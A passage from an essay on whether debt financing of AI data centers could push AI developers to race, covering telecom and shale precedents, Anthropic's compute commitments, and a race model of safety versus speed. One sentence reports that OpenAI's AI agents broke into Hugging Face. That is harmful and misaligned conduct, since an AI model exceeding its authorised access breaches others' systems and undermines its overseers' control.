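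Network owners also swapped capacity. If two companies sold each other $100 million of capacity, neither ended up with more cash, but each could report $100 million of revenue. Each could also treat its purchase as a long-term investment, so the cost barely affected that year's profit. Global Crossing and Qwest both made such swaps. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB warns that circular financing of chips can likewise "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". But a cloud company that buys chips from a supplier that has invested in it gets chips it can rent out, whereas many of the swaps gave companies capacity they had little use for.

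WorldCom hid its costs more directly. It paid other phone companies to carry its calls and recorded billions of dollars of those fees as investment in equipment, which spread the expense over many years. It admitted to $3.8 billion of this in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy the next month. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false accounting. The fraud delayed WorldCom's losses and may have encouraged rivals to spend, because they compared their own results with its inflated profits.

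Most of the fiber remained after its owners went bankrupt. Global Crossing listed more than $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and an investor from Singapore later bought about 61 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million. New owners who had paid so little could offer low prices, which hurt rivals that still had their old debts. Internet companies later benefited from the cheap capacity. Data center buildings and power connections could be reused in a similar way, though most chips could not.

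The boom shows clearly that credit made overbuilding possible, since construction collapsed once investors stopped providing money. The boom is weaker evidence that companies overbuilt because they were already in debt, because a debt-free company that believed the traffic forecasts would also have wanted to lay cable, though it might have run out of money sooner.

### Shale drillers and their lenders

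American shale oil companies are a closer match for neoclouds. A shale well produces most of its oil early, so a company must keep drilling to maintain its income and the value of its collateral, much as a neocloud must keep buying chips. For most of the 2010s, shale companies as a group spent more on drilling than their operations brought in, and covered the difference with loans, bonds and new shares. Many went bankrupt after oil prices fell in 2014 and again in 2020. By then investors were demanding cash instead of growth, and the surviving companies drilled cautiously even when prices recovered.

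Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017), in *Drilling and Debt*, show how debt affected the timing of this work. They studied 3,578 projects over a period that included early 2015, when oil for delivery in six months cost about 11 percent more than oil for immediate delivery. They estimate that a company that had drilled a well but not yet started production could have raised the well's value by 10 percent by waiting three months.

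The most indebted fifth of companies instead started production an average of 1.1 months earlier than the other companies' behavior would predict, at a cost of about $124,000 a well. They often did so just before their banks reviewed their loans. Highly indebted companies completed 145 percent more wells in the month before a review than in the month after, compared with 63 percent more for companies with little debt.

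The researchers conclude that indebted companies finished wells before a review to show the bank more collateral, since a producing well counts for more than an unfinished one. The wells they finished before a review also produced 43 percent more oil a day than those they finished afterwards. A shortage of cash doesn't explain the timing, because finishing a well cost about $3.5 million and took at least ten months to pay back. Only one of the highly indebted companies was breaching its loan terms.

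These results fit Gilje's finding that indebted oil companies explored less. In both studies, debt moved companies toward projects that lenders would value and away from risky ones. The study behind these results measured when companies finished wells, not how many they drilled in total, and the cost was modest, at about 1.2 percent of the owners' stake. An indebted data center owner might likewise hurry to open a half-ready site before a refinancing, or accept a lower rent to have a tenant in place.

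### How large is the AI boom compared with earlier ones?

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that US investment in data centers and chip factories was about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025. That was similar in size to the shale boom and half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were more than five times as large relative to their economies.

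The AI boom has grown a lot since then. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, expect capital spending by the five hyperscalers to equal 2.4 percent of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent for telecoms in the late 1990s. Their figures include spending abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so they aren't directly comparable with the BIS figure. Even so, the AI boom is probably now much larger than the shale boom.

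GDP growth slowed by an average of more than one percentage point after the earlier booms ended. It slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was small compared with those in Japan and Australia, so a boom's size is a poor guide to how much growth slows afterward. The BIS economists also found little evidence that investment booms raised growth over the following five years, even when new technology drove them.

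The comparison doesn't separate booms financed with debt from those financed with companies' own money. Borrowing was central to Japan's property boom, whereas large mining companies paid for much of Australia's mining boom out of their earnings. Companies can overbuild either way, though the losses spread further when banks have lent the money.

### Is the prize simply very large?

Companies may also keep building because they expect AI to be worth enough to justify it. Wachter and Wachter try to infer how much it would have to be worth. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to the equipment's productivity, so if productivity tripled, the company would want three times as much.

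The estimate starts with the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022. If that spending only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. They have spent or are expected to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. That is about what it would cost to expand the stock to 2.7 times its size in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. So the spending makes sense if AI-related productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7.

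Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this shows what managers must believe, not whether they are right. Managers could be caught up in a bubble, or each could expect to win a market that only one of them can win. Because the estimate also assumes that the companies, as a group, are not destroying value, it can't be used as evidence against debt-driven overbuilding.

The estimates for each company are more useful here. The implied increase in productivity is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle has the weakest credit rating of the five and has expanded fastest relative to its starting point, as risk-shifting would predict. But it started from only $5 billion a year, and Microsoft, whose finances are very strong, has the second-highest estimate.

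A company might also overbuild deliberately because running short would cost more. Suppose an extra data center loses 3 if demand is weak, while not having it costs 8 in lost business if demand is strong. The company should build if the chance of strong demand is above 27 percent, so a sensible company could end up with too much capacity almost three times out of four. A string of disappointing projects therefore wouldn't prove that its decisions were bad.

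Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, argues that not making its AI bets is arguably the bigger risk for Alphabet. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief investment officer, said the company would spend "significantly more" in 2027. Shontell also asked her about a warning from Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who expects the boom to destroy a great deal of American capital because cheap Chinese models will make AI hard to sell at a profit. Porat pointed to strong demand and a shortage of capacity. If Wood is right, having too little capacity will cost companies much less than they feared.

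### How could we tell these explanations apart?

| Explanation | Who would build most after returns fall? | How would investors react to a new spending plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-shifting | Heavily indebted companies, often without signed customers | Shares rise and bonds fall |
| Managers who like to expand | Companies with plenty of cash and little debt | Shares fall |
| A very large payoff or costly shortages | Companies with the best prospects, whatever they owe | Shares rise and bonds hold steady |

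For the hyperscalers, the evidence is against risk-shifting. Сизов (2026), writing for InternetUA, reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12 percent in one day in October 2026, losing about $500 billion of value, after it reported results and spending plans. Amazon's fell 7 percent. Alphabet also reported weaker growth in search advertising, so the fall in its shares does not show that its spending is wasteful. Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened too, so owners were not gaining at the lenders' expense. By these figures, Alphabet had been worth about $4.2 trillion, more than 40 times its long-term debt of $98 billion in June, so its owners would bear nearly all of the loss from a bad data center.

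Neoclouds are where risk-shifting could matter, but their share prices are less helpful for detecting it because one announcement often combines news of a customer, a loan and a construction plan. The proportion of new capacity without a signed customer would be more informative. If chip rents fell and the most indebted neoclouds built more of this capacity while similar companies with less debt stopped, that would be good evidence of risk-shifting. If the indebted ones stopped first, debt overhang or strict lenders would be the better explanation.

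The comparison requires a change in debt costs unrelated to a company's prospects, because lenders may lend more to companies with better projects. Loans that fall due from 2027 to 2029 could provide one, because borrowers agreed to most of those dates years earlier. Researchers could check whether indebted operators rush to open sites shortly before refinancing, as shale companies did with wells. Such a rush would show that debt affects when they build. To show that it affects how much they build, researchers would also need to find that these operators started more new sites than similar companies whose loans fell due later.

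## Could these debts make AI developers less careful?

Some of the companies that owe this debt, such as Meta and Alphabet, also develop AI models, and they could easily afford to delay one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so any pressure from lenders would reach them through their contracts. A project vehicle or neocloud needs the developer's rent to make fixed payments to its lenders, and the developer needs money from customers or new investors to pay that rent. If the developer expects its next model to bring in much of that money, it has a reason to hurry so that it can pay next year's bills.

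That reason would exist even if the developer had no competitors. If a developer that falls behind can't pay its bills, the reason becomes a cause of racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster than a developer thinks prudent for fear of falling behind.

### Who pays if Anthropic doesn't?

In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance computers for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Lenders arranged much of it early in the year, before Anthropic's revenue surged. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), separate companies owe the debt, and Anthropic owes rent to those companies or their tenants.

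The deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June provides about $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A special-purpose vehicle buys the chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, the chip company Broadcom will cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5 percent, partly because its lenders are also last in line for repayment.

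Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. A company called Fluidstack rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. By July, Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*).

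If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Broadcom and Google would bear much of the loss. The lenders they protect have little reason to care when Anthropic releases its next model, but Broadcom and Google have more reason, because they also profit when Anthropic uses more chips. Google's interests are mixed, since it owns shares in Anthropic and also sells competing models.

### What the developers have promised to pay

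Anthropic disclosed its compute commitments before its shares began trading in November 2026. The latest total is $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The details of the largest contracts in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

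| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
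| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums in its contracts even if it uses less computing. This makes the contracts work much like debts, although Anthropic hasn't borrowed anything under them.

The SpaceX contracts are much more flexible. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so Anthropic could cut its spending by about $37 billion a year within months if it wanted to slow down. But Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that SpaceX can end the contracts on the same notice, possibly before Anthropic's other capacity is ready.

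OpenAI has published much less. In late 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon over seven years, and news reports put its contract with Oracle at about $300 billion over five years. The announcements didn't include exit terms, and OpenAI's right to cancel late orders from CoreWeave is one of the few that outsiders know about.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to pay Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly".

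Anthropic's own figures indicate how fast its revenue would have to grow. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the bills after September 2027 will average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. At that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to pay these bills, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. Its revenue had grown twelvefold in the previous year, so growth on this scale is plausible, but probably not with the models it sells today.

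### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Only the winner builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster.

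Enmity is a number that measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. It would then succeed safely with a probability of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). The follower has no reason to overtake if

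*s* − 0.3 ≤ *s* × (1 − enmity), which means *s* ≤ 0.3 ÷ enmity.

The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to 1, at which it still wins.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70 percent |

The model doesn't include debt, but debt could raise enmity. A developer with large fixed bills might go bankrupt if it came second, while one with few might still run a good business. If those bills raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster in this invented example would rise from 40 to 60 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams or knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger.

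The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and that making AI safer always slows a developer down. Neither assumption fits today's market very well. Several developers sell AI models of similar quality, and a business might pay more for an AI it trusts. The model is more realistic if the first company to automate AI research would pull far ahead of the others. Even then, it can only suggest that debt would make a race more dangerous, since nobody knows how much a developer's bills affect its fear of losing.

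### What would six weeks of caution cost?

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. At that rate, six weeks of computing costs about $4.6 billion.

A developer with fixed commitments owes this money whether or not it delays a model, so it can't save on computing by waiting. Suppose a delay would leave all its computers idle for six weeks and cost it $5 billion in revenue. If it paid only for the computing it used, it would save $4.6 billion and end up $0.4 billion worse off. If it had to pay for the idle computers anyway, it would be $5 billion worse off, more than twelve times as much.

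In practice, a developer wouldn't leave all its computers idle. It could use them to serve customers with existing models, test those models or do safety research. The next table shows how much this reduces the waste.

| Share of computers the new model would have used | Value of their other work, compared with their cost | Computing wasted in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | $4.6 billion |
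| Half | None | $2.3 billion |
| Half | Half | $1.2 billion |
| Half | Equal | None |

Anthropic may be close to the last row because it is short of computing capacity. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it moved computers from training to serving customers, it might need to rent less at those prices. A developer with few customers couldn't save money this way, so a delay would cost it more.

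The developer's cash also matters. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments in September 2026, before it raised more by selling shares. That would cover the $70.7 billion due over the following year even if the company had no revenue, though it would also have to pay its staff. A developer with $3 billion in cash might have to release its model to pay the next six weeks' bills.

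Anthropic can also put off some of its rent. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for leased chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). This payment in kind, agreed in advance, eases the pressure now but leaves Anthropic with more to pay later. If it left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

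A delay will become more expensive as the commitments grow. If Anthropic's bills average $117 billion a year after September 2027, six weeks of bills will total about $13.5 billion.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use that model for research into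 making AI more capable.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic might extend the training delay and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Sacrificing development work in this way suggests that a developer owing $900 billion can still slow down somewhat.

But Anthropic had unusually little to lose by delaying training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company had plenty of cash, that its shares had started trading 11 days earlier, and that customers could still use its existing models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, when it would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That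 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If so, it lost even less by delaying. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how Anthropic used its computers in December.

The pause on general release is a better test, because Anthropic gives up revenue from new models for as long as the pause lasts. If Anthropic kept it in place for many months while rivals took its customers, that would be strong evidence that the need to pay its bills doesn't determine its decisions.

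The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small.

The 14-day wait may delay superintelligence more than the training delay would, probably because it applies to every new frontier model, including those that would do much of the later research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has proposed that lawmakers require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing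 to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic has shown that it can afford a small amount of caution. Amodei has written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic has not shown that it can afford caution for anywhere near that long. A year of computing at the third-quarter rate would cost $40 billion, and rivals could win many of Anthropic's customers in that time.

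Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent that day despite the decision to delay, adding about $190 billion to its value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The rise doesn't show that investors like delays, because the shares had recently been cheap, many other technology shares rose on the same day, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a new kind of encryption. Still, such a large rise would be surprising if investors had thought the delay threatened Anthropic's ability to pay its bills.

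OpenAI has also paused training for safety reasons, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI relies more on investors' money than Anthropic does, yet its financial commitments evidently left room for at least a short pause after a serious incident, though they may leave less room to pause before one happens.

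### Have financing terms hastened a release?

Some of Anthropic's funding depends on growth. Zinner describes two such arrangements, which mostly give the investors shares in return. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but it can defer money tied to Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

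A revenue target could encourage a developer to release a model early. If the developer needed another $1 billion of sales by December to unlock $5 billion of funding, releasing a model in November instead of January would be worth far more than the two months of extra sales. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been in that position, because it says it has historically exceeded Google's targets, and it had drawn none of the money by June 2026. The targets are blacked out in the public contracts, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic might come to missing one.

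Amazon's milestones reward Anthropic for taking on more computing power, however it uses that power. The extra capacity adds to the bills that revenue from future models must cover, though the milestones don't directly reward releasing a model early.

Financing terms have hurried other decisions at AI developers. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Investors can therefore impose a deadline that matters to a developer, but this one concerned OpenAI's legal structure, and SoftBank was buying shares rather than lending money.

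There is no documented case of a loan, revenue target or planned stock market listing leading a developer to release a model earlier than it thought safe. Companies seldom publicly explain their release dates, and few would admit to this reason, so the lack of cases is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened.

A listing can also reveal risks, because US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important ones. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress, so investors learned about this risk before they bought shares.

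### When lenders slow AI down

Debt can also slow AI development when lenders charge more or refuse to lend. Epoch AI argues that this is unlikely to limit computing growth soon. Anthropic announced its expansion when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to it, including the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee. These commitments are good evidence that money was available in the first half of 2026, but CoreWeave's bond yields have since risen sharply and QTS has cut a planned debt sale.

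Higher interest alone would probably have a small effect. If the $24 billion of chip debt at 5.75 percent had been at 8.5 percent instead, the extra interest would have been $660 million a year, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's current spending on computing.

A credit crunch, in which lenders refuse to fund new projects at almost any interest rate, would matter much more. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned computing as conditional or terminable, partly because some suppliers still need financing, buildings or approvals. If those suppliers couldn't borrow, Anthropic would get less computing than it planned, but it generally wouldn't have to pay for what it didn't receive.

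Slower growth in computing would give safety researchers more time, but a funding crunch could also make a financially weak developer less careful. It might cut safety research to save money or release an unfinished model to raise cash, and the developer with the least cash would be most tempted to do so. A severe crunch would probably still slow progress across the industry, because training the largest models requires so much computing.

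Lenders might also ask for more caution directly. If a model causes a disaster, enormous lawsuits could leave the developer unable to repay its lenders, so they should dislike the gambles that risk-shifting makes attractive to owners. Banks seem to have restrained struggling oil companies for similar reasons.

However, most lenders to AI projects are poorly placed to do this. They have lent to the owner of a building or a set of chips, who has no control over the tenant's models. Guarantees from Google and Broadcom give these lenders even less reason to try, as would a government guarantee. Google and Broadcom would be better placed to demand safety conditions, because they would bear the losses, but the known terms of their deals concern revenue, capacity and payment.

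### Pressure that would exist without debt

Competition would give developers a strong reason to hurry even if they had no data center debt. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but loses by doing so alone. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that AI companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing", so that each can see that the others have slowed down too.

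States also add pressure to race. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason not to stop development. A government could hold that view even if developers borrowed nothing.

Shareholders may want speed too, but Anthropic's structure limits their influence. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally elect most of its directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' profits.

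These protections don't work against creditors and suppliers. The trust can elect directors who will ignore shareholders demanding an earlier release, but Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments. As long as Anthropic has far more cash than bills, these obligations make little difference. If its revenue stalled after 2027 and its cash ran low, its directors might have to choose between releasing a model they had doubts about and missing a payment.
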